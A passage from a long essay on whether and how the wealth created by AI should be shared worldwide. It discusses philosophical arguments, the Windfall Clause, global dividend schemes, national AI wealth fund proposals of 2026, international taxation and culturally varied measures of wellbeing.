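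The obvious objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the good it makes possible, which could be vast. But this reply makes the premise much harder to accept, because if a huge benefit can make any sacrifice count as "little", the modest duty becomes nearly as demanding as the utilitarian one. The argument is safest where sharing is inexpensive, as when a company publishes a method or lets clinics use an existing model at cost.

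A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. Philosophers known as luck egalitarians think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that people with good luck should help to correct this. This luck-of-birth argument doesn't depend on who caused the poverty, so disputes about colonial history or trade can't defeat it.

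Libertarians accept that birth is a lottery, but they think duties come from wrongs done or promises made, not from bad luck alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can only insist that unfairness gives people weighty reasons to act, and point to their other arguments. A second objection is that fairness might require money rather than technology. They answer that access to earlier technologies strongly influenced which countries grew rich, and that rich countries are not sending money on the scale required. This answer supports using technology to make the world fairer, but it doesn't explain why poor people would have a stronger claim on an AI company than on any other equally rich company.

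### Shared knowledge and common goods

The argument from shared knowledge does single out the people who build AI, because it concerns what they used to build it. Modern AI runs on logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago. Its makers also depend on public universities, power grids, miners, teachers and the writing of millions of people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe science as a practice that lasts for generations. They conclude that those who take from it should put something back, and that everyone who contributes to it today should get something in return.

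Robert Nozick attacked this kind of reasoning in 1974. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and each run it for a day, while you enjoy listening from your window. He thought that this didn't oblige you to give up a day when your turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the listener, collected public knowledge on an industrial scale and built products from it to sell. That seems right, and it makes the argument stronger against AI companies than against most users of old ideas.

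The argument from contribution has more trouble showing that everyone is owed a share. An infant or a subsistence farmer may have contributed nothing that a model uses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best approximation is to make sure that everyone benefits. But some differences in contribution are easy to see. English speakers have supplied far more text than speakers of small languages, so payment by contribution could send most of the money to countries that are already rich.

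The case for sharing AI's gains with everyone can rest on common ownership of nature. In 1797 Thomas Paine argued that the uncultivated earth belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the rest of society rent. He proposed using that rent to pay each person £15 at the age of 21. Data centres use land, minerals and water, so by Paine's reasoning everyone is owed a return on those resources. That return might be small, though, because natural resources account for only part of AI's value.

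Catholic teaching goes further, holding that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, a principle it calls the universal destination of goods. It accepts private property but requires owners to consider other people's needs when they use it. In 1991 Pope John Paul II described know-how and technology as a form of ownership no less important than land. Pope Leo XIV applied this tradition to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), his first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite his teaching in support of common ownership. On this view a company may own a model, but people who need what it can do have a claim that comes before the company's wish to exclude them, even if they contributed nothing. This argument has a religious foundation, so a secular government would need a different one.

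Campaigners already use the secular version of this argument. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls AI a common inheritance and asks for a permanent, unconditional income funded by AI's gains.

### Unjust rules

The last of the five arguments concerns the world economy. Many philosophers think a society's main institutions must be fair to everyone who lives under them, because people cooperate through these institutions, can't opt out of them and face penalties for breaking their rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say trade agreements, financial rules and sanctions now create the same conditions across borders. They think these international rules fail even an undemanding test of fairness. For example, trade rules often protect industries in rich countries, and whoever seizes power in a country gains the recognised right to sell its oil.

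Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that the duty to remedy unjust trade rules falls first on the rich states that wrote them, but that companies share it if they profit from the unjust system or have the power to offset it. This argument depends on contested facts more than the others do. Trade also helped hundreds of millions of people in Asia leave extreme poverty, so an economist could accept the principle and deny that the system as a whole wrongs the poor. The duty would also end if the rules became fair.

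### What the inventor may keep

Inventors can still be rewarded. Article 27 itself protects their "moral and material interests", and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that effort, cost and a larger contribution can all justify a larger return. They reject only the claim to exclusive benefit. Libertarians often derive that claim from self-ownership, arguing that because people own themselves, they own what they make. But owning a thing means that everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission, and it is hard to see how one person's work could impose that duty on billions of people who never agreed to it.

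Nozick had an answer to this as well. A researcher who makes a new drug and refuses to sell it leaves other people no worse off than if the drug had never existed. That defence suits a drug better than AI, which can take away income people already had. Lorna, for example, would have been better off if the insurer's software had never existed.

The five arguments make a good case that people everywhere have some claim to AI's gains, but they don't establish how large that claim is. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list factors that should affect the amount, including how great the unmet needs are and how much good the technology could do, but they give no figure, so anyone who wants to turn the claim into payments has to choose one.

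### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise, before anyone knows which of them will earn profits of historic size, to give away part of any such profits. In its illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of world output, a threshold above Apple's 2018 profits of about 0.06%. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

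The table applies these rates to a world output of about $120 trillion and a population of 8.3 billion.

| One company's yearly profit | Share of world output | It would owe | Per person in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | $0 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $11 billion | $1.30 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $30 |
| $7.2 trillion | 6% | $1.2 trillion | $146 |

The promise would be a contract with a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money and could sue for it. Much of the proposal is about whether directors may sign such a contract. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must act in the company's interest and keep donations "reasonable", and judges have used the tax deduction limit of 10% of income as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when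 it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5 billion but were a reasonable award when the company was small.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting by 10% a year and adjusting for the 1% chance reduces the expected cost of signing in 2019 to $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The expected cost rises quickly as a windfall becomes nearer and more likely. For a company with a 10% chance of reaching the same profit in ten years, the same method gives about $170 billion. Directors would then be less willing to sign and shareholders more likely to sue, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

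Critics most readily point to evasion as a weakness. To prevent it, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind parent companies and subsidiaries, and would count the proceeds as profit if a company sold its AI business. Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution* that a company can keep its profits low by spending the money, and so put off reaching the threshold indefinitely.

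The rates also depend more on how concentrated profits are than on the total wealth AI creates. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would together owe about $96 billion a year, while a single company with the same total profit would owe about $1.9 trillion. And investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in non-voting shares to reduce that problem, but say the clause may not be worth pursuing if the problem can't be solved.

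Many people would rather tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier, shorter version of the proposal, concedes that taxation might be better overall. But it argues that a contract needs only a company's consent, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and that most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it.

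So far, companies have preferred to design their own promises. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Shares avoid the problem of hidden profits because they gain value even when a company reinvests everything. But companies can drop voluntary limits. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, then removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

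### A payment to every person

A global dividend is a regular payment to every person in the world from wealth that AI creates. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, a group that works on the idea, imagines a worldwide investment fund that would hold the wealth and pay it out. She considers several ways to fill the fund and finds a weakness in each:

- Shares in AI companies are harder to evade than a promise of profits, but the fund would have to get them early and guess which companies will win.
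- AI developers could require large customers that replace many workers to pay into the fund. This works only if the developers act together.
- Governments could tax AI profits or capital income and pass on part of the revenue. They would have to coordinate, and might do so only in a crisis.

The legal side is less developed. Yelizarova wants each person to hold a durable claim simply by being a person, though no existing body of law provides one. She also suggests that if AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright, the public could ask for an income in exchange. In *Global Justice Report*, Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) instead propose a Global Justice Fund that would pay "country dividends" aimed at equal access to education and health. Paying people directly bypasses corrupt governments, but a government can build things that no single recipient could, such as a hospital.

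Two American schemes show that regular payments from a common asset can work. Alaska pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year from its oil wealth. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. Tribal law gives Cherokee members a firmer entitlement than Alaskans have. Alaskans don't own their fund, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, a decision that the state's supreme court upheld. In both schemes, one government already controlled the asset and knew who its people were, an advantage that a global fund would lack.

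Giving people shares to keep or sell is riskier. In the early 1990s Russia handed out vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand markets, so they sold their vouchers to brokers for very little, and ownership became concentrated among a few people. A similar scheme in Czechoslovakia went better, which Yelizarova attributes to public information campaigns and a more stable economy. But the contrast is less clear than this suggests, because Czech investment funds gathered most of the vouchers and some managers looted the companies they controlled, while many of the largest Russian fortunes came from later auctions. Still, poor people who own something valuable will often sell it cheaply. A dividend that nobody can sign away, like Alaska's, protects them from this.

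### What the sums come to

One percent of world output, divided equally, is roughly $145 per person per year. That is less than a day's pay for an American earning $60,000 a year, but it would raise the consumption of an average person in extreme poverty by at least a fifth.

Sharing the wealth of today's AI companies among everyone alive would give each person little. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Dividing the whole company equally would give each person a one-time payment of about $210. If a fund instead held all the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each person would get about $8 a year. The 5% in the Public Benefit Fund would provide a one-time payment of about $10.50 each.

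Yelizarova proposes starting with the poorest. The same 1% of world output, shared among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, would give each of them nearly $1,500 a year, or about $4 a day, which would put them all above the World Bank's line. But it would be unfair to someone on $3.10 a day, who would get nothing while poorer neighbours overtook them. A rising income floor, which tops each person up to a set level, avoids this and costs much less, but somebody has to find out what each person earns.

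### When AI could pay for a basic income

How far AI would have to advance before its profits could pay for a basic income depends partly on how much of the profit governments can collect. In Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, the economy consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. AI makes the machines more productive at the tasks they can already do, and this increases the income of whoever owns them. The government takes part of that income and pays it out. The formula gives the lowest productivity at which the payments are affordable:

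γ* = (1/α) × [ b × (Aκ)^(1/σ − 1) / (Θ(1 − c)) ]^σ

Here γ* (gamma) is the productivity of AI on automated tasks, measured relative to automation before AI, which is set at 1, and b is the cost of the payments as a share of national output. Θ (theta) is the share of AI income that the public captures, c is the share lost to running costs, and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that machines can do. A is general productivity, κ (kappa) is the capital stock relative to yearly output, and σ (sigma) is how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another.

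Nayebi tests a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of national output. At a capture rate of 14.5%, roughly the share of corporate profits that the US federal government collects, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation to fund the payment. If the government captured a third, AI would have to be 3.2 times as productive. Because σ is 0.66, each further increase in capture helps less, and even at a capture rate of 100% AI would have to be about 1.6 times as productive. For a smaller payment costing 5% of output, AI would have to be 3.3 times as productive at the 14.5% rate.

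The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Varying running costs alone within a plausible range moves it between 4.8 and 7.6. The model also assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, based on a 2023 report. Raising that share to 60% lowers the threshold from 5.6 to 3.9. Nobody has measured γ for a whole economy, so the model can't show whether the AI systems of 2026 have already passed the threshold. It more reliably shows that better tax collection can substitute for a good deal of technical progress.

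Paying everyone on Earth $145 a year would cost about 4% of American output. If the United States paid for it alone and spent nothing from the same source at home, a rough estimate from the same formula puts the threshold at about 2.8 at the current capture rate. A country that mainly imports AI services has much less to tax, because the profits usually appear in other countries. Nayebi doesn't treat a state's power to tax an AI company as proof that it alone deserves the money.

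## The case for putting a country's own citizens first

Most governments that can tax an AI company would spend the money at home, and several leading philosophers have given reasons to think this is permissible. Their argument is compatible with foreigners mattering equally. A mother can believe that her son and a neighbour's son matter equally and still pay for her own son's schooling first, because he is hers to raise. Defenders of partiality, the view that people may favour those they have special ties with, think citizenship works in a similar way. They argue that people who fund one another's hospitals and live under the same laws owe each other more than they owe strangers.

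The best defences of national partiality rest on what states do to their citizens and what nations decide for themselves, because a family is a weak model for a country of some 340 million people, most of whom will never meet.

### Assistance, sovereignty and responsibility

John Rawls thought economic inequalities within a society were fair only if they worked to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to apply that rule across borders and proposed a duty of assistance instead. Under this duty, richer peoples must help "burdened societies", whose history, poverty or lack of skills keeps them from running decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can govern itself decently and protect basic human rights, even if it is still much poorer than those that helped it.

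Rawls defended the cut-off with an example. Two countries start out with equal wealth and populations. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax it for the benefit of the second, which had freely chosen its path. His test is whether a society's institutions work, rather than whether each person has enough, as in the sufficiency view. Ghana holds competitive elections and changes governments peacefully, so Ghanaians might have no claim on AI profits under Rawls's duty, although they are far poorer than Americans.

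Rawls's example is persuasive because both countries chose their own paths. It fits AI less well, since nobody in Accra or Cebu decided how fast American companies would automate call centres. He could answer that every country faces shocks from abroad and that its own political culture largely determines how it copes. His critics reply that unjust international rules also keep countries poor.

Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), put more weight on the power of the state. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and pay its taxes, and it claims to do this in their name. Each citizen is therefore subject to the rules and partly responsible for them. Nagel argued that this combination is what entitles a citizen to ask why the rules leave her with less than someone else. On this view, Lorna can ask this of the Philippine government but not of the US government, which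 doesn't claim to act for her. Nagel thought people in rich countries still have a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need abroad, but that full distributive justice, which covers inequality above that level, would require a shared sovereign.

Nagel's view has the odd result that a government owes the least to the people it affects without giving them any say. Arash Abizadeh pointed out that border guards coerce foreigners too. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel objected that Nagel allows only full justice or bare humanitarian aid, even though bodies such as the World Trade Organization make rules that poor countries can't realistically refuse. An obligation between these two seems more plausible for AI, since one country's decisions about exports and safety may shape economies everywhere.

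David Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) starts from nations instead of states. He compares a nation to a firm run by its employees. If the majority votes for a polluting manufacturing process, a worker who voted against it still shares the cost of the clean-up, because she shares the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to persuade the others. In the same way, Miller argues, members of a nation share responsibility for how its decisions turn out, and a nation that invested well in science may keep most of what it gains. He limits this claim for people under a dictator or a colonial power, who didn't make the decisions, and for children, who inherit the results of choices their grandparents made.

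Miller also separates responsibility for an outcome from responsibility for putting it right. Responsibility for putting it right can fall on whoever caused the harm, whoever benefited from it or whoever is best able to help. If Lorna's family fell below a minimum of basic rights, any of these grounds could make people outside the Philippines responsible for helping. Above that minimum, she would have to rely on her own government for help.

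Rawls, Nagel and Miller, who offer the most careful versions of partiality, all accept that a rich country has duties to people in desperate need. They disagree with the impartial view about what it owes beyond that minimum, and most of an AI windfall would be left over once the minimum was met.

### Taxes, voters and payment systems

Unlike any global body, a national government can also compel companies to pay and quickly send money to most of its people. In spring 2020 the US tax authority sent about 160 million pandemic payments in little more than two months. A global fund would have to build such a system in countries where many people have no official identity document. Voters can also remove a government that wastes the money, whereas the fund's managers would answer to no electorate.

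Voters also have a reason to defend a dividend that most of them receive, while few recipients of foreign aid can vote for it. Someone who cares equally about everyone might therefore prefer a secure national scheme to a global one that the next government cancels.

This practical case is weakest for the people who need help most. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that special duties to compatriots are a way of dividing up general duties to everyone, the way a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If a patient's doctor is missing, the other doctors have to look after that patient. Similarly, on Goodin's view, when a state is too poor or too weak to help its people, the duty to help them passes to other states.

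### The national proposals of 2026

Several plans proposed in 2026 would share AI's wealth only within a single country. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would benefit "every citizen" of the United States, including people who own no investments. The company could donate shares to start the fund, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, which would leave its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks about a public ownership deal. At the valuation of up to $1 trillion that OpenAI was seeking, according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or a one-time sum of about $146 for each American.

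President Trump has discussed taking voluntary stakes in several AI companies. He said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", as Saunders recounts in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Neither version includes anyone abroad. The government had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The idea was still under discussion on 1 November, when Kyrylenko (2026) criticised it for concentrating power in Washington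 in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*.

Supporters of national schemes can point to the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose about fourfold after the U.S. government bought a stake, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. But the practical case for these schemes assumes that voters can see what officials do with the money. The government's existing portfolio lacks the special inspector general and the congressional oversight panel that came with the 2008 bank rescue, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested 27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

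Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the most detailed plan. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue issue new shares to the government until it held half of all their shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. Chipmakers, data-centre operators and robotics firms would also count as AI companies. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, and Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs.

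Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would put $350 billion a year toward direct payments "to the American people" and services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates the first payments at more than $1,000 a person. People abroad would get nothing, and foreign savers whose pension funds own shares in the AI companies would lose half of that holding. Divided among everyone on Earth, the same money would come to about $42 each per year.

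The bill's reasoning supports a wider group of recipients than the bill lists. Its findings describe AI as built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity". This argument from shared knowledge gives a Kenyan novelist as good a claim as an American one. Sanders could reply that Congress can legislate only for the United States and that other parliaments may tax their own AI companies, but most countries have no such companies to tax.

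The bill is unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on 18 June, and BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, listed no later action as of August. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it did pass.

South Korea's version is the least developed and is still only an idea. Saunders describes a proposed tax on the excess profits of the country's big chipmakers. An official called it a "national dividend", which suggests that Koreans would receive the money, and no provision has been published for anyone outside Korea. The chips go into data centres around the world, so customers in many countries would help to fund a dividend paid in Korea.

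### A company that earns in forty countries

Suppose an American AI company has yearly sales of $100 billion and profits of $40 billion. It makes 40% of its sales at home and the rest in 39 other countries, including 1% in the Philippines. It sells its software over the internet and has offices only in the United States. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory, so this company pays tax on its profits only in the United States.

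The table compares that outcome with two other ways of dividing the profit, assuming a 21% tax rate everywhere. The middle row follows a draft treaty that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 2023. The treaty would divide a quarter of the largest companies' profit above a 10% margin among the countries where their customers are.

| Which countries may tax the profit | United States collects | Other 39 countries collect | Philippines' part of that |
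|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters country taxes all of it | $8.4 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin | $7.5 billion | $945 million | $16 million |
| Customers' countries tax all of it, in proportion to sales | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | $84 million |

With $84 million a year, the Philippine government could pay 28,000 workers like Lorna the $3,000 a year she lost. Under the first rule, the government gets nothing, while its other revenue falls. Lorna used to owe roughly $250 a year in income tax but now earns too little to owe any.

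The Philippines can still charge its 12% value-added tax on the company's sales, but Filipino customers would pay much of it. Some governments have tried to tax the revenue of foreign technology companies directly. Canada dropped its planned tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The OECD treaty can't take effect without the United States, and Trump rejected the wider tax deal on his first day back in office.

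Tax doesn't always follow headquarters. Companies can assign their patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country such as Ireland and book profits there. They can also threaten to leave, and critics quoted by The Center Square expect the Sanders levy to drive AI companies offshore. The bill tries to prevent this with rules for foreign takeovers of American AI companies. The combined firm would still count as American if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers mostly stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Firms with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. These rules would help keep tax revenue in the United States rather than Ireland, but they wouldn't help countries such as the Philippines.

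The example shows a gap in the case for partiality. A government's right to spend its revenue on its own citizens doesn't determine how much of a company's worldwide profit it may tax, just as a parent's right to feed her own children first doesn't determine which groceries are hers. Partiality also applies to every government. If the US government may put Americans first, the Philippine government may put Filipinos first, but it needs revenue to do so.

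Defenders of the present rule reasonably argue that American taxpayers funded much of the early research, American investors took the risks, and a customer in Manila receives the software they paid for. Buying a company's product doesn't normally make the customer a part-owner. The usual reply is that the sale also depends on Philippine courts, networks and schools, so the Philippines has contributed to the profit and is entitled to tax some of it. That supports giving the customers' countries a share, but it doesn't settle how large the share should be.

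National funds could make such a settlement harder to reach. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that owning stakes would give the US government a financial incentive to help the companies grow. Americans who received dividends would also have a reason to oppose foreign taxes on those companies. If the Sanders fund owned half of the company in the example, the fund would bear half of any extra tax the company paid abroad.

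### Why a leading country might share anyway

A government that cares only about its own citizens may still gain from benefit sharing, meaning efforts to give other countries access to AI's economic or social benefits. The United States depends on allies to build its AI systems. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines made by only one company, based in the Netherlands. Allies who expect a share of the gains have more reason to keep supplying the chips and machines, and to enforce export controls that cost them sales.

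Safety is another reason to share the gains. A country might agree to strict rules on dangerous systems, or give up building its own, in return for money or access to the leader's models. Cullen O'Keefe, who helped develop the Windfall Clause, has proposed a coalition of this kind called "Chips for Peace". With fewer rivals racing to catch up, the leading country could slow down and test its systems with less risk of losing its lead. A serious rival might want more than money, though. China would be giving up a source of military power, and it could reasonably ask for a say in how the United States used its most capable systems.

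Stability and export markets abroad matter to Americans too. A country that loses a major export industry will buy fewer American products. It may also default on its debts or fall into conflict, and its people may leave. The United States spent about $13 billion rebuilding western Europe under the Marshall Plan after 1948, partly to contain communism and partly to restore its trading partners. Europeans benefited enormously, which shows that a country can adopt a generous policy for selfish reasons.

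But most poor countries lack the strategic value that western Europe had. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that rivalry between the United States and China will push poorer countries to pick a supplier and then depend on it. They note that earlier promises did little for equity. For example, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually not received the resulting pandemic products in exchange.

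Evidence from foreign aid supports the worry. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average when that country takes a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. When its two-year term ends, the aid falls back almost at once, although the country's needs are the same and only the value of its vote has changed.

Aid can also stop altogether. In 2025 the US government closed its main aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes. AI could make promises even harder to enforce, because other countries might be unable to punish a country that is far enough ahead for breaking an agreement. Saunders makes a related point about dividends at home, that a gift is easier to withdraw than a concession people fought for. He also gives the best counterexample. Bismarck granted German workers social insurance in the 1880s to weaken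 the socialists, and the system lasted. But German workers lived under the state that had made the promise and could press it to keep paying, which people abroad can't do.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain for better terms because AI companies want to enter its huge market, and that regional alliances might give smaller countries similar leverage. A leading country could also make its promises harder to break by handing over shares outright or placing money with a third party. It would have good reason to do that for Taiwan or India, but much less for Malawi, which makes no advanced chips and where about seven in ten people live in extreme poverty.

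## The case for letting each culture define a good life

Philosophers who disagree about how much rich countries owe Malawi mostly agree on how to tell whether Malawians have gained. They would check incomes and health, or ask people to rate their lives. Other thinkers argue that any single world measure of wellbeing contains one culture's idea of a good life, usually a Western one, and that governments and companies that use it to guide AI will impose that idea on everyone else. They think each community should set its own aims for AI.

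One argument for this view is that the people who live in a place usually know best what they value. Another is that they have the authority to decide for themselves. An adult may refuse a medical treatment that would help, and a community may likewise have the right to keep an AI system out of its schools even if outsiders could show that pupils would benefit. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises that these peoples have a right to self-determination and a right to set their own priorities for development.

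A culture that defines a good life for itself may choose to build technology as well as to refuse it. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days and trained its own speech-recognition system. It kept control of the recordings, so outside companies need its permission to use them.

### Ubuntu and buen vivir

People usually explain ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that social harmony is the greatest good and that even success through aggressive competition damages it. The philosopher Mogobe Ramose explains ubuntu with a Sotho proverb meaning that anyone who must choose between keeping wealth and saving another person's life should save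 the life.

Someone who took ubuntu as the standard would look first at relationships. Many South Africans belong to a stokvel, a savings club whose members pay in every month and take turns receiving the pot. Suppose an AI lender offers cheaper credit and a club closes. Its former members save money and may be just as satisfied with their lives, so figures for income and life satisfaction would show no loss. But they no longer meet every month and are less likely to notice when one of them falls ill, which on Tutu's view is a serious loss.

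Buen vivir, Spanish for "living well", is the usual translation of the Kichwa phrase *sumak kawsay*. In *Visión indígena del desarrollo en la Amazonía*, Viteri Gualinga, an Amazonian Kichwa trained in anthropology, says that Indigenous societies have no concept of development as a progression from an underdeveloped state to a developed one. He says they also don't define wealth and poverty by how many goods people have. He sees the goal of every human effort as creating the material and spiritual conditions for a "harmonious life". David Choquehuanca, an Aymara thinker who was then Bolivia's foreign minister, extended this harmony to the natural world, calling plants and hills our siblings (quoted in Gudynas, 2011).

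By this standard, software that helped a logging company find the most valuable trees would do harm even if it raised local incomes, while sensors that helped villagers catch illegal loggers would be a gain even if nobody earned more. Self-rule matters as well. In 2003 Franco Viteri Gualinga, then president of Sarayaku, a Kichwa community in the Ecuadorian Amazon, called freedom the ultimate goal of sumak kawsay. His statement opens the anthology *Sumak Kawsay Yuyay* (Hidalgo-Capitán, Guillén and Deleg, 2014). Sarayaku took Ecuador to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for letting an oil company explore its land without consulting the community, and won in 2012.

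### How happy people want to be

Psychologists have tested part of this view by asking whether people everywhere want to be as happy as possible. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) combined their own survey of 12,819 people in 49 countries with older data on 7,167 people in 41 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Respondents said how satisfied they were with their lives, and then how an ideal or perfect person would answer the same questions.

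In the 49-country survey, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the highest possible level. About a quarter did not want to be happier, although their scores were below the maximum. In Germany, 86% placed the ideal at "very happy" or above. At least 70% of people in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan placed it below that level, as did 81.5% in Bhutan, whose government has its own happiness index. People in WEIRD countries set the ideal higher, with a correlation of about 0.5 after controlling for their actual satisfaction.

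The difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Krys and colleagues report a gap of almost two standard deviations between northwestern Europe and everywhere else, but they calculate it from country averages, which vary much less than individual answers. On the survey's nine-point scale, where 7 means very happy, the average ideal was 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. People may also describe a perfect person differently from the life they want for themselves. Differences in how people use the scale could distort the comparison, though Krys and colleagues note that extreme answers are rarer in WEIRD countries, which should have made the gap smaller.

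Even a modest difference in how much satisfaction people consider ideal can lead to poor advice. When Japanese students reported lower life satisfaction than students elsewhere, the OECD told Japan's government to address the problem. According to Krys and colleagues, the OECD's experts did not consider that Japanese people might have a lower ideal level of satisfaction. Governments that pursue satisfaction alone may also neglect other goods, such as meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found, across 132 countries, that people in the most satisfied societies tended to report less meaning in life.

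A survey's questions can also suit some cultures better than others. In *Happiness around the world*, Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave two questionnaires to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. The American questionnaire has four questions and treats happiness as personal, with questions such as whether respondents are happier than their peers. The Japanese one has nine questions about getting along with others, freedom from worry, and being as happy as the people nearby. The researchers then measured each questionnaire's reliability, which is high when people answer its questions consistently, as they should if the questions all concern the same thing.

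| | American scale | Japanese scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lowest country | 0.59 (Senegal) | 0.74 (Uganda) |
| Highest country | 0.94 (United Kingdom) | 0.90 (Peru) |
| Correlation of reliability with cultural closeness to the United States | 0.57 | Not significant |

The Japanese scale works better across countries, but both scales had their lowest average reliability in Africa, so neither works equally well everywhere. The American scale's wording may be part of its problem. In its last question, respondents rate how much they resemble people who are generally not very happy. In Kenya, Pakistan and Vietnam, their answers were almost unrelated to their answers to the other three questions. Gardiner and colleagues recommend dropping that last question.

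People who scored high on one of the two scales also tended to score high on the other in every country. The correlation averaged 0.79, though it was only 0.31 in Indonesia and 0.36 in Uganda. Such agreement would be surprising if cultures had wholly different ideas of happiness. The evidence is a stronger reason to measure more things than to give up on shared measures. *Introduction to a culturally sensitive measure of well-being* (Krys, Haas and colleagues, 2023) measures more by combining life satisfaction with the Japanese kind of happiness, taking account of how much each country's people idealise each one. One drawback is that a change in a country's ideals could then change its score even if nobody's life had changed.

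### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

Surveys can show that ideals of a good life differ, but not whether every ideal deserves the same respect. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen both judge lives by people's capabilities, but they disagree about how much each society should decide for itself.

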